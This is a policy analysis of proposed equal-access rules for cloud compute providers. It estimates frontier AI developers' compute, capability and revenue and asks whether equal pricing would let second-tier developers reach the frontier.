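# Would Equal Access to Compute Disperse AI Power?

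## What would an equal-access rule require, and why might it disperse power?

An equal-access rule for computing power would legally require companies that rent out data centres to serve all lawful customers and to treat similar customers alike in access, price and quality. Legal scholars and policy groups in the United States and Europe have drafted versions of this rule, partly because they expect it to stop a handful of firms from controlling advanced AI.

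These companies rent out compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to build and run AI models. Developers can buy and house their own chips, but most rent capacity in a cloud provider's data centres. Renting out computing is an old idea. As Hogg and Bulla (2026) note in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956, expected companies to sell computing as they sold telephone service, with each subscriber paying only for the capacity it used.

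Three American companies rent out most cloud computing. Amazon Web Services holds about 28% of the world market, Microsoft Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026). These shares cover all cloud services, not just AI. The parent companies, along with Oracle and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Together they own most AI chips, though Meta mainly uses its chips itself.

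Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the industry as a stack of four layers: chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for instance, is an application that uses an OpenAI model. The model (in their example) runs in Microsoft's cloud, and the cloud runs on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. An equal-access rule would act on the cloud layer, but the change in power its supporters hope for would have to occur one layer up, among the companies that build models.

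Those companies use compute in two ways. Research compute goes into the experiments, data generation and training that produce a new model. Inference compute runs a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. A firm that builds an application on somebody else's model needs only inference compute, while one that wants to match the best models needs very large amounts of research compute before its new model earns anything. The proposals don't distinguish between these uses, so a rule could help application companies a good deal and would-be model builders very little.

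A frontier developer is an organisation whose best models are at or very near the highest capability reached so far. A second-tier developer trains its own general-purpose models but trails the frontier, typically by months or more. If the rule dispersed power as its supporters hope, some second-tier developers or newcomers would become frontier developers.

### The rule as proposed

Narechania and Sitaraman want cloud providers to serve all customers and to charge transparent, uniform and public prices. They borrow the model from older network industries, in which companies publicly filed their prices and could not charge anything else. Open access and equal pricing are both needed, because a provider that had to serve a rival but could charge it any price would price it out. Regulators of some networks went further and set the rates themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman's outline for the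 cloud layer does not go that far, so a provider could still charge every customer the same high price.

American antitrust law does not already require equal access. In 2009 the Supreme Court considered a complaint from internet providers that AT&T charged them high prices for wholesale lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them in the wholesale market, and so no duty to set prices that let them compete. Five years earlier, it had declined to either adopt or reject the doctrine that the owner of an "essential facility" must share it with rivals. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that lawmakers would have to write the duty into law in advance, since courts are unlikely to find it in existing law and would act only after years of harm.

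*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, contains the most detailed draft of the rule, written as a sample bill. It would make it unlawful for a cloud provider to discriminate among "similarly situated" users in access, price or quality of service. The ban would extend to users that the provider owns, has invested in or has a partnership with. Under the bill, Amazon, which had put $8 billion into the AI developer Anthropic, could not give Anthropic better terms than it gave a comparable rival.

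The sample bill then bans a list of specific practices:

- committed-spend discounts, which reward a customer for promising to spend a given sum, and all other volume discounts;
- cloud credits, the free allowances that providers hand to start-ups and other new customers, along with free trials;
- priority for affiliated companies when capacity is scarce;
- egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud;
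- bundles of cloud services with unrelated products;
- the use of customers' non-public information to guide the provider's other business decisions.

Providers would also have to publish their prices and discounts, their policies for refusing service, and their rules on who gets priority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and a company harmed by a violation could sue for three times its losses.

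A third version goes further on price. The Open Markets Institute's consultation paper *Cloud & AI Development Act* asks the European Union to make cloud providers post their terms, offer them to everyone and show that their prices are proportionate to actual costs. The pricing requirement comes close to the rate regulation that Narechania and Sitaraman leave out of their sketch.

Ramzanali's draft exempts private clouds, meaning compute that a company owns and uses itself, and this exemption may matter as much as what the rule contains. He gives Meta as the example and concedes that the policies would not undo this kind of integration. He leaves private clouds out because companies of all sizes still run their own machines, and most of them distort no market. But the exemption is a big one among the largest AI developers. Hogg and Bulla note that Meta and SpaceX have recently begun to rent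 out capacity. Because the draft has no size threshold, it would cover that side of their business, though presumably not the chips they keep for themselves.

Google is a difficult case because it both rents out compute and trains leading models. The draft counts a provider's own subsidiaries among the users it must treat equally. But a provider could keep its training clusters separate from the ones it rents out and argue that they are a private cloud, and the draft does not settle whether the rule would then cover them. A separate section of Ramzanali's bill would forbid cloud providers to own businesses that develop or sell AI models. Narechania and Sitaraman likewise call equal access a possible "second-best" to separation for stopping a company from favouring itself, because a regulator can see who owns a business far more easily than it can police how that business treats each customer.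 Ramzanali holds that each of his measures would work alone, but the equal-access rule by itself lacks the ownership ban, which would deal most directly with Google.

The sample bill also does not define "similarly situated." A start-up that wants a thousand chips for a month might not count as similarly situated to a developer that wants a hundred thousand for five years. The ban on volume discounts would stop a provider from charging less per chip for larger orders, but differences in contract length, deposits and delivery dates might remain. The bill also covers only the cloud layer, so it would not restrict chip makers' decisions about whom to supply. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider a similar duty for chip designers and manufacturers while chips remain scarce.

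### Where the law stood in late 2026

Europe has come closest to acting. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Azure the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large digital platforms (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). The two have six months to comply, and Kirkwood puts the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide turnover.

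Most of the resulting duties make it easier for customers to leave a provider. Gatekeepers must let users switch between software services on their clouds and must provide continuous, real-time data portability. They also may not exploit the commercial data that business customers generate, according to Open Markets Institute Europe in *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*. These duties don't require a provider to sell compute to every AI developer on the same terms. Kirkwood adds that few of the law's articles were written with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits the sector. The Open Markets Institute wants an equal-access duty in the EU's separate Cloud and AI Development Act, which was still a proposal in December 2026.

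Making it easier to leave a cloud provider may not change much. The three largest providers began waiving egress fees for departing customers in 2024, but Hogg and Bulla find that the waivers had almost no practical effect. They cite a report for the Commission that put one-off transfer costs below 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. They think bundling products does more to keep customers from leaving.

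Ramzanali's text of September 2025 was a model for the US Congress to take up. An earlier bill that Congress did not pass, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act of 2021, would have barred large platforms from favouring their own services and from discriminating among users. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with the states, whose utility commissions already oversee services such as electricity and could also oversee the cloud.

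### The advocates' reasons

One argument for the rule is that cloud providers should treat their customers fairly. Like much of the case for the rule, this argument doesn't depend on how many companies build frontier models. Nie and colleagues compare today's cloud contracts with those of the American railways before regulation, when Standard Oil secretly received rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid the full rate. The modern evidence is thinner, but Ramzanali reports, from an FTC investigation, that hyperscalers gave better prices to business partners, especially AI developers in which they had invested. In one instance, a provider moved a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner.

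Fair dealing also covers a supplier's power to cut off a customer. Amazon suspended the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, saying Parler could not effectively remove incitement to violence. Google and Amazon stopped the messaging service Signal from using a technique that had kept it available in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Someone can think Amazon was right about Parler and still want such cases decided by a public rule rather than by the supplier's judgement.

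An equal-access rule could also lower the price of compute by limiting cloud providers' margins. Narechania and Sitaraman put the margins of large providers at around 30%, and the Open Markets Institute gives a range of 20 to 40%. If a rule eliminated a 30% margin, which is more than any regulator would attempt, a given budget would buy about 43% more compute (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Almost any customer would welcome that saving, but it would not be nearly enough for a developer that needs ten times the compute it has.

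The advocates also expect more innovation. A provider that sees a customer's product succeed on its platform can copy it or favour its own version, and investors who foresee this may never fund the product. Economists have modelled such "kill zones" around dominant platforms. As a counter-example, Narechania and Sitaraman point to the early internet, where rules kept the companies that carried traffic from controlling the services that used their lines, and those services multiplied. But their example concerns applications, and building a web service on somebody else's network cost little, while training a frontier model is expensive.

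An equal-access rule could provide all of these benefits without producing any new frontier developers. It would still have been worth passing, but it would not have dispersed power as hoped.

### The argument for dispersal

The following case for dispersal combines points from Narechania and Sitaraman's article and the other proposals, though the article does not present them as a single chain of argument.

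1. Power over AI comes largely from building and controlling the best models.
2. Unequal terms for compute keep capable developers back.
3. Equal terms would let more of them reach the frontier.
4. More frontier developers would mean less concentrated power.

Step 1 rests partly on control of information and partly on money. If most sources of information come to rely on a few models, the owners of those models gain outsized influence over what people read and discuss. Large profits also pay for lobbying, which gives the owners a say over taxes, labour law and AI regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, already reduce this power, because such models still depend on the same few cloud providers, which can promote rival models of their own.

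Nie and colleagues locate the technology giants' "systemic power" in the cloud. If they are right, a rule that limits what cloud providers may do to their customers would reduce that power directly, whether or not anyone new reached the frontier. This is a respectable argument for using the rule to restrain companies that already hold power, but it doesn't support the claim that power would spread.

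For step 2, advocates can point to the FTC's findings and a pattern of alliances. The Open Markets Institute argues that AI challengers have little choice but to join forces with a technology giant, since the giants control the compute. It cites Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Mistral and Amazon's with Anthropic. But OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers that grew with the help of the kind of privileged arrangement the rule would forbid. Their history shows that compute on special terms can help a company reach the frontier, but not whether compute on ordinary terms would do the same.

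Step 3 has the least support. Narechania and Sitaraman write that equal access "would enable more model developers to build and train new models", but this sentence follows their proposal to open up commercial stores of data and does not refer to the cloud. More model developers would also not necessarily mean more developers at the frontier, because the frontier is relative. If a rule made compute cheaper for everybody, the leaders would buy more of it too, which would raise the standard a newcomer has to meet.

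The reasoning for step 4 is that users with several good models available can leave a bad one, so a flaw or bias in any one model does less damage. But the number of developers may be misleading, because developers are not always independent of one another. By 2025, for example, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both held stakes in Anthropic while building their own models.

The argument works only if all four steps are true. If, for example, each step had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

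### Binding constraints

Steps 2 and 3 both depend on compute being the binding constraint on developers just behind the frontier, though advocates rarely say so. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits the result, so more of any other input helps little until that shortage eases.

Suppose that each competitive model takes 100 units of compute, 20 experienced researchers and one large data set, always in those proportions. The number of models a developer can build is then the smallest of its units of compute divided by 100, its number of experienced researchers divided by 20, and its number of large data sets.

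| Situation | Compute | Researchers | Data sets | Models it can build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 300 | 40 | 4 | smallest of 3, 2, 4 = **2** |
| Twice the compute | 600 | 40 | 4 | smallest of 6, 2, 4 = **2** |
| 20 more researchers | 300 | 60 | 4 | smallest of 3, 3, 4 = **3** |
| Both changes | 600 | 60 | 4 | smallest of 6, 3, 4 = **3** |

At the start, the number of researchers limits output, so doubling the compute adds no models, while hiring 20 people adds one. After that, both compute and researchers limit output, so adding only one of them would not help. If a developer began with the same staff but 100 units of compute, compute would limit it to one model, and doubling the compute would double its output.

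Real development is more flexible than this. A company with plenty of compute can use some of it to generate training data or to let a small team run more experiments. Extra compute is therefore usually worth something, though it may be worth much less than its price.

How much an equal-access rule helps a developer that appears short of compute depends on the developer's funds, which also buy the other inputs. If a well-funded developer has been turned away by a cloud provider or left at the back of the queue, the rule could solve that problem entirely. A developer that cannot afford the posted price benefits only to the extent that the price falls.

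Testing the four steps requires knowing who the frontier developers are, whose compute they use, and how much of the gap equal terms would close. It also requires knowing whether talent, know-how or data would run short first, which developers would gain, and whether the gains would go mostly to foreign rivals. The record of other networks that lawmakers opened to competitors is relevant to step 3, as is the alternative of governments supplying the compute themselves. Step 4 needs separate evidence, because power could stay concentrated even with more developers at the frontier.

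## How many frontier developers are there, and whose compute do they use?

In late 2026 there were two frontier developers by revenue, three by capability and five by compute. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify on all three measures, Google on capability and compute, and Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI developer inside Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX) only on compute.

The difference matters for the dispersal argument. If ample compute reliably produced a leading model, the counts by compute and by capability would agree.

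### Five developers by compute

The fullest figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The group estimated how much compute five American developers were using for research and inference combined at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Middle estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
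| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, have such wide ranges that either could have been first. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI.

None of the five publishes a full inventory of its chips, so Epoch AI estimated the totals from what each had disclosed. OpenAI had reported that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converted that capacity into 1.74 million chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

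Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's compute on a guess by a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch multiplied this by an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt to get about 1.19 million H100-equivalents (1,377 megawatts × 865). By this estimate, Anthropic's fleet was two-thirds the size of OpenAI's, but its cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% as large. That could be because its chips were cheaper or because much of the capacity arrived late in the year.

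The estimates for Google and Meta depend on how much of the parent company's fleet the AI lab gets, which is largely guesswork. Google owned about 5.0 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that 69% of them were installed and running and that DeepMind used 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million. For Meta, it assumed that 74% of 2.3 million chips were running and that 52% of those served the lab, which comes to about 1.0 million after adding some rented capacity. The Meta lab's share could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because SpaceX has disclosed a good deal about its two large data centres near Memphis. Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000 for SpaceXAI rather than 615,000, a difference too small to matter here.

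Epoch AI has measured five frontier developers so far. *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines the term to also include organisations that compete on capability with less compute, such as the leading Chinese labs. Epoch AI started with American companies because it knew them better. It also has no good figure for the in-house AI teams at Microsoft and Amazon.

A year later, these were still Epoch AI's latest figures for all five, but such figures go out of date quickly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By mid-2026, SpaceX's Memphis sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, of which SpaceXAI kept about 1.1 million. Anthropic has probably been gaining on OpenAI, since its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

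### About three by capability

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides a common scale for counting developers by capability. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points translates roughly into months. The table applies that conversion to each developer's best score among models released by mid-June 2026.

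| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate months behind the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
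| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 | 148.9 | 11 |

A cut-off of three months gives two frontier developers, six months gives four, and a year gives all nine. The scores also have wide margins of error. GPT-5.5 Pro's range is 158 to 170 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 153 to 163, so the gap between them could be much smaller or larger than six points. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively, which would inflate the scores of most of the Chinese models in the table.

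The number of frontier developers depends on the date as much as on the cut-off. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, when it was within a point of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It fell behind because those two released stronger models in the spring. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months.

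Later models suggest that Google is still a frontier developer. On a spreadsheet test published alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, Google's Gemini 4 scored 38%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 30%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 23%. One company's test of one skill isn't enough to rank the developers, but the results are consistent with there being three at the frontier, and Meta is close enough that a reasonable person could count four.

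SpaceXAI is the clearest example of a developer whose models are weaker than its compute supply would suggest. It had the fifth-largest supply, yet by mid-2026 its best model trailed those of four Chinese developers. The mismatch was starker for its earlier Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5, though it labels its estimates speculative. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher. SpaceXAI's record suggests that compute is not enough to produce a frontier model, though it may be necessary.

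### Two by revenue

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI was earning over $40 billion a year and Anthropic $65 billion in the summer of 2026. It cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the entire generative AI industry. Every other company that mainly develops models, including Mistral and the Chinese labs, was earning less than $1 billion a year at last report. China's six leading AI firms, some of which also have large businesses outside AI, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

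By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Rates like this extrapolate from a short period, but Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is in line with them (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). The comparison with OpenAI is less reliable because, when a customer buys a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own cut.

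Revenue is a poor way to measure Google and Meta as AI developers, because they earn much of their return on AI indirectly, through search and advertising. User counts are also hard to compare. OpenAI serves around a billion people, but Google puts AI-written summaries in its search results, and its total depends on whether everyone who sees one counts as a user of its models.

### The effective number of developers

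A simple count gives SpaceXAI and OpenAI equal weight, though OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute. The effective number of developers accounts for such differences. It is one divided by the sum of the developers' squared shares of compute, so it equals the simple count when all shares are equal and falls as they become more unequal.

The five middle estimates add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents, which gives shares of 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%. The squares of these shares sum to about 0.222, and 1 ÷ 0.222 ≈ 4.5. Compute was therefore about as concentrated among the five developers as it would be among 4.5 developers with equal shares.

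Suppose that an equal-access rule brought in a sixth.

| Developers | Plain count | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The existing five | 5 | 4.51 |
| With a newcomer using 0.1 million H100-equivalents | 6 | 4.65 |
| With a newcomer using 1 million | 6 | 5.44 |

The smaller newcomer raises the plain count by 20% but the effective number by only 3%, because the effective number is based on squared shares and the newcomer's share is just 1.6%. Even so, renting its 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost nearly $1.2 billion a year at about $1.34 an hour each, the long-contract price that Epoch AI assumes for Meta in 2025.

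Faster growth among the leaders could easily outweigh the effect of such an entrant. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute in a year while the other three tripled theirs, the effective number would fall from 4.5 to 4.3. The estimates are also uncertain. If OpenAI's compute is at the top of its range and the others' is at the bottom of theirs, the effective number is 3.8.

These are shares of the listed developers' combined use, not of all the world's compute. Adding the Chinese labs would raise the number, and the choice of measure changes it even more. The same formula gives 1.9 when applied to OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer revenue.

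### Owners and users

The companies that own AI chips are mostly not the ones that use them to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, these companies rent chips to customers and also use them for their own AI labs and other products, such as the systems that choose which posts and ads people see. How they divide the chips among these uses is unclear.

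OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Anthropic reported in its IPO filing that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their 6.1 million H100-equivalents would be about 38% of a world total of 16 million. That total assumes that chips are first used three months after they are sold. With a six-month delay, the total drops to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises closer to half. The rest probably goes to smaller model developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and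 work in fields such as biology and robotics.

So the frontier developers had not bought up all the compute, and a second-tier developer could in principle outbid another user for some of it. But the share left for others is shrinking. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of tight supply and of a rise of about 30% in chip rental prices in 2026. If the two held 20% of the world's compute and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would hold about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

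### What the rule would reach

How far the rule would reach each developer depends on how much of its compute the developer buys from a cloud provider.

OpenAI buys nearly all of its compute. Its main suppliers have been Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, and it has since signed with Google and Amazon. The rule would cover almost every chip OpenAI uses, but with five suppliers, it does not lack access. Ramzanali's sample bill might even raise OpenAI's costs, because it bans volume and committed-spend discounts.

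Anthropic is also a tenant, and its listing documents describe the danger that the rule's supporters have in mind. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its suppliers and could "prioritize their own compute needs." They might also learn about its business from how it uses their clouds. The sample bill's bans on favouring affiliates and on exploiting customers' private information address both worries. The three companies have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models, which gives them some reason to keep it supplied.

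Anthropic has spread its purchases across several providers. A draft of the filing listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds SpaceX and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic is also arranging for partners to build and run data centres that it will lease for $125.2 billion over five years. Leasing an entire facility falls between buying ordinary cloud services and owning the compute, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the rule covered it. If it didn't, the rule would cover less of Anthropic's compute each year.

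Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of that half and 57% of the rest. On those figures, about 62% of DeepMind's compute is outside Google Cloud. The remaining 38% mostly runs Gemini models for business customers, so even a rule that covered everything inside Google Cloud would barely affect the training of new models.

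Meta rented perhaps 9% of its lab's compute at the end of 2025. That share should rise, because Meta has signed large contracts with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. The rule would cover those purchases but not the chips Meta keeps for itself. SpaceXAI rented about a tenth of its compute and got the rest from SpaceX. How the rule would treat a provider's own training clusters is unsettled, and this matters as much for SpaceXAI as for Google because SpaceX now rents chips to Anthropic and others.

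The compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, plus what Meta and SpaceXAI rented, made up about half of the five developers' total at the end of 2025. Including DeepMind's use of Google Cloud brings the share to about 60%. The rule would therefore most affect OpenAI and Anthropic, the two frontier developers with no parent company to supply them. Google pays no cloud provider's margin on its own chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they cost Google under $1 an hour per H100-equivalent, when customers on long contracts were paying $1.30 to $1.60. If the rule ended OpenAI's and Anthropic's negotiated discounts but left Google's internal costs alone, that gap would grow.

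## Would equal terms close the gap in compute?

Equal terms would close only a small part of the gap. Suppose one developer spends $5 billion a year on research compute, another spends $200 million, and the larger one gets a 40% discount. The larger developer gets about 42 times as much compute. If both paid the same price, it would still get 25 times as much. Equal terms could do more for a developer that has the money but can't find a provider willing to sell. This was a common problem in early 2026, though it had eased for small orders by the end of the year.

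### Refused, or unable to pay

An equal-access rule is mainly a remedy for refusal, so it matters how often providers turn away customers who could pay.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* that many providers set a fixed price for on-demand chips, which customers rent without a long contract, and seldom change it. When demand rises, they sell out, and a customer willing to pay the posted price gets nothing. If providers instead raised their prices until demand matched supply, chips would go to whoever could pay the most and refusals would be rare.

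This happened in early 2026, when on-demand capacity sold out for every type of chip. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported a similar rise of about 30%. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and concluded that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of the money was for capacity that would open later.

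A shortage lets providers choose their customers. In the spring of 2026 they could insist on longer contracts and larger prepayments. They could also favour a partner, as in the FTC's example of the start-up moved down the queue, though a single case doesn't show how often that happens. A rule against such favouritism wouldn't increase the supply of chips, so moving one customer up the queue would move another down. Even if a provider treated customers equally by serving them strictly in the order they booked, most of its chips would still go to the large developers that booked years ahead.

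Some start-ups had plenty of cash in 2026 but still struggled to rent chips because they had no credit rating. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, trace the problem to the lenders behind "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. Neoclouds borrow to buy their chips, and their lenders usually want a five-year contract with a hyperscaler that has a strong credit rating, or a guarantee from one. Start-ups prefer short contracts because they plan to raise more money before renting more chips. The few neoclouds still offering one-year contracts in July 2026 sometimes demanded the whole price in advance. Start-ups therefore rented fewer chips than they needed, or chips of a different kind, and often had to wait months for them.

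There is also good evidence that developers can find compute if they can pay for it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) describes an October 2026 price survey that drew on listings from 34 providers. Frontier developers rent from several providers at once, including their own competitors. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for compute from December 2026, and Google already pays SpaceX $920 million a month. These deals show that a provider will supply a rival that pays enough, but they are little evidence of how it would treat a smaller rival.

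### The market in late 2026

Supply had loosened by the end of the year. Rental contracts for the B300 and GB300, two of Nvidia's best chips, became 10% cheaper in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on SemiAnalysis data, attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. For most of 2026, almost all new chips had gone into five-year contracts with large AI labs and hyperscalers, which found it easier to raise money. Then several sources of shorter rentals appeared together:

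- Nvidia and partner cloud companies were preparing more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts, some of it for short rentals.
- A new American export rule had freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting.

By early December, a buyer could reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for February 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Brokers also told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved and no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

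The improvement was mostly in small orders. Elon Musk said that prices were falling for orders of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk rents out large clusters, so he has a reason to say their price is rising. But he was also trying to rent chips so that SpaceX could keep more of its own for training (华尔街见闻).

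The split matters because training a frontier model takes a large cluster with fast connections between its chips, while serving users or running small experiments often doesn't. A second-tier developer looking for a few thousand chips in December 2026 could probably have found them. It might have been turned away if it wanted 50,000 connected chips, but few developers outside the frontier could have paid for that many. The large contracts that AI labs sign start at about 50 megawatts, or 24,000 GB300s. At $4.00 per chip an hour, the six-year contract price given by Nishball and colleagues, a contract of that size would cost about $840 million a year (24,000 × $4.00 × 8,760 hours).

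### The budget and the price

The amount of compute a developer can rent is its budget divided by the price, so the gap between two developers is

compute gap = budget gap × price gap.

The budget gap is the larger budget divided by the smaller one. The price gap is the smaller developer's price divided by the larger developer's price.

If one developer has a research budget of $5 billion and another has $200 million, the larger budget is 25 times the smaller. If the larger developer also gets a 40% discount, it pays $0.60 for compute that costs the smaller one $1, so each dollar buys it 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as much. It can therefore buy 25 × 1.67 ≈ 42 times as much compute. Under equal terms, it could still buy 25 times as much because of its larger budget. The smaller developer would have to double its compute about 4.6 times to catch up, down from 5.4 times before the rule.

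Actual rental prices give the same result. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues put the price of a GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year one. A developer spending $200 million could rent about 3,400 chips for a year at the one-year price. A developer spending $5 billion a year could rent about 143,000 at the six-year price, again 42 times as many.

The 40% discount in this example is probably generous to the rule. Other comparisons give smaller discounts:

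| Comparison | Higher price per hour | Lower price per hour | Discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300, one-year or six-year contract, July 2026 | $6.75 | about $4.00 | 41% |
| B200, listed price or private deals, April 2026 | $5.24 | $3.82 | 27% |
| B300, listed price or private deals, April 2026 | $5.20 | $4.03 | 22% |
| SpaceX's Blackwell chips, small or large clusters, before late November 2026 | $15.00–15.50 | $10–12 | 20–35% |

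The figures for private deals come from computedesk's *What does a B300 cost?*, and those for SpaceX come from IT之家. With a 25% discount, the gap would be 33-fold before the rule and still 25-fold after it.

The rule would be least likely to remove the biggest discount in the table, because developers get it for committing longer. To get the $4.00 price, a developer spending $200 million a year would have to promise $1.2 billion over six years. Many start-ups don't know whether they will still exist by then. Unless lawmakers treated customers on one-year and six-year contracts as similarly situated, the smaller developer would keep paying $6.75.

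Competition can also remove large customers' discounts without a rule requiring equal terms. In November 2026 SpaceX cut its price for small clusters to roughly what its largest customers were paying. The cut did not bring small customers' budgets any closer to Anthropic's.

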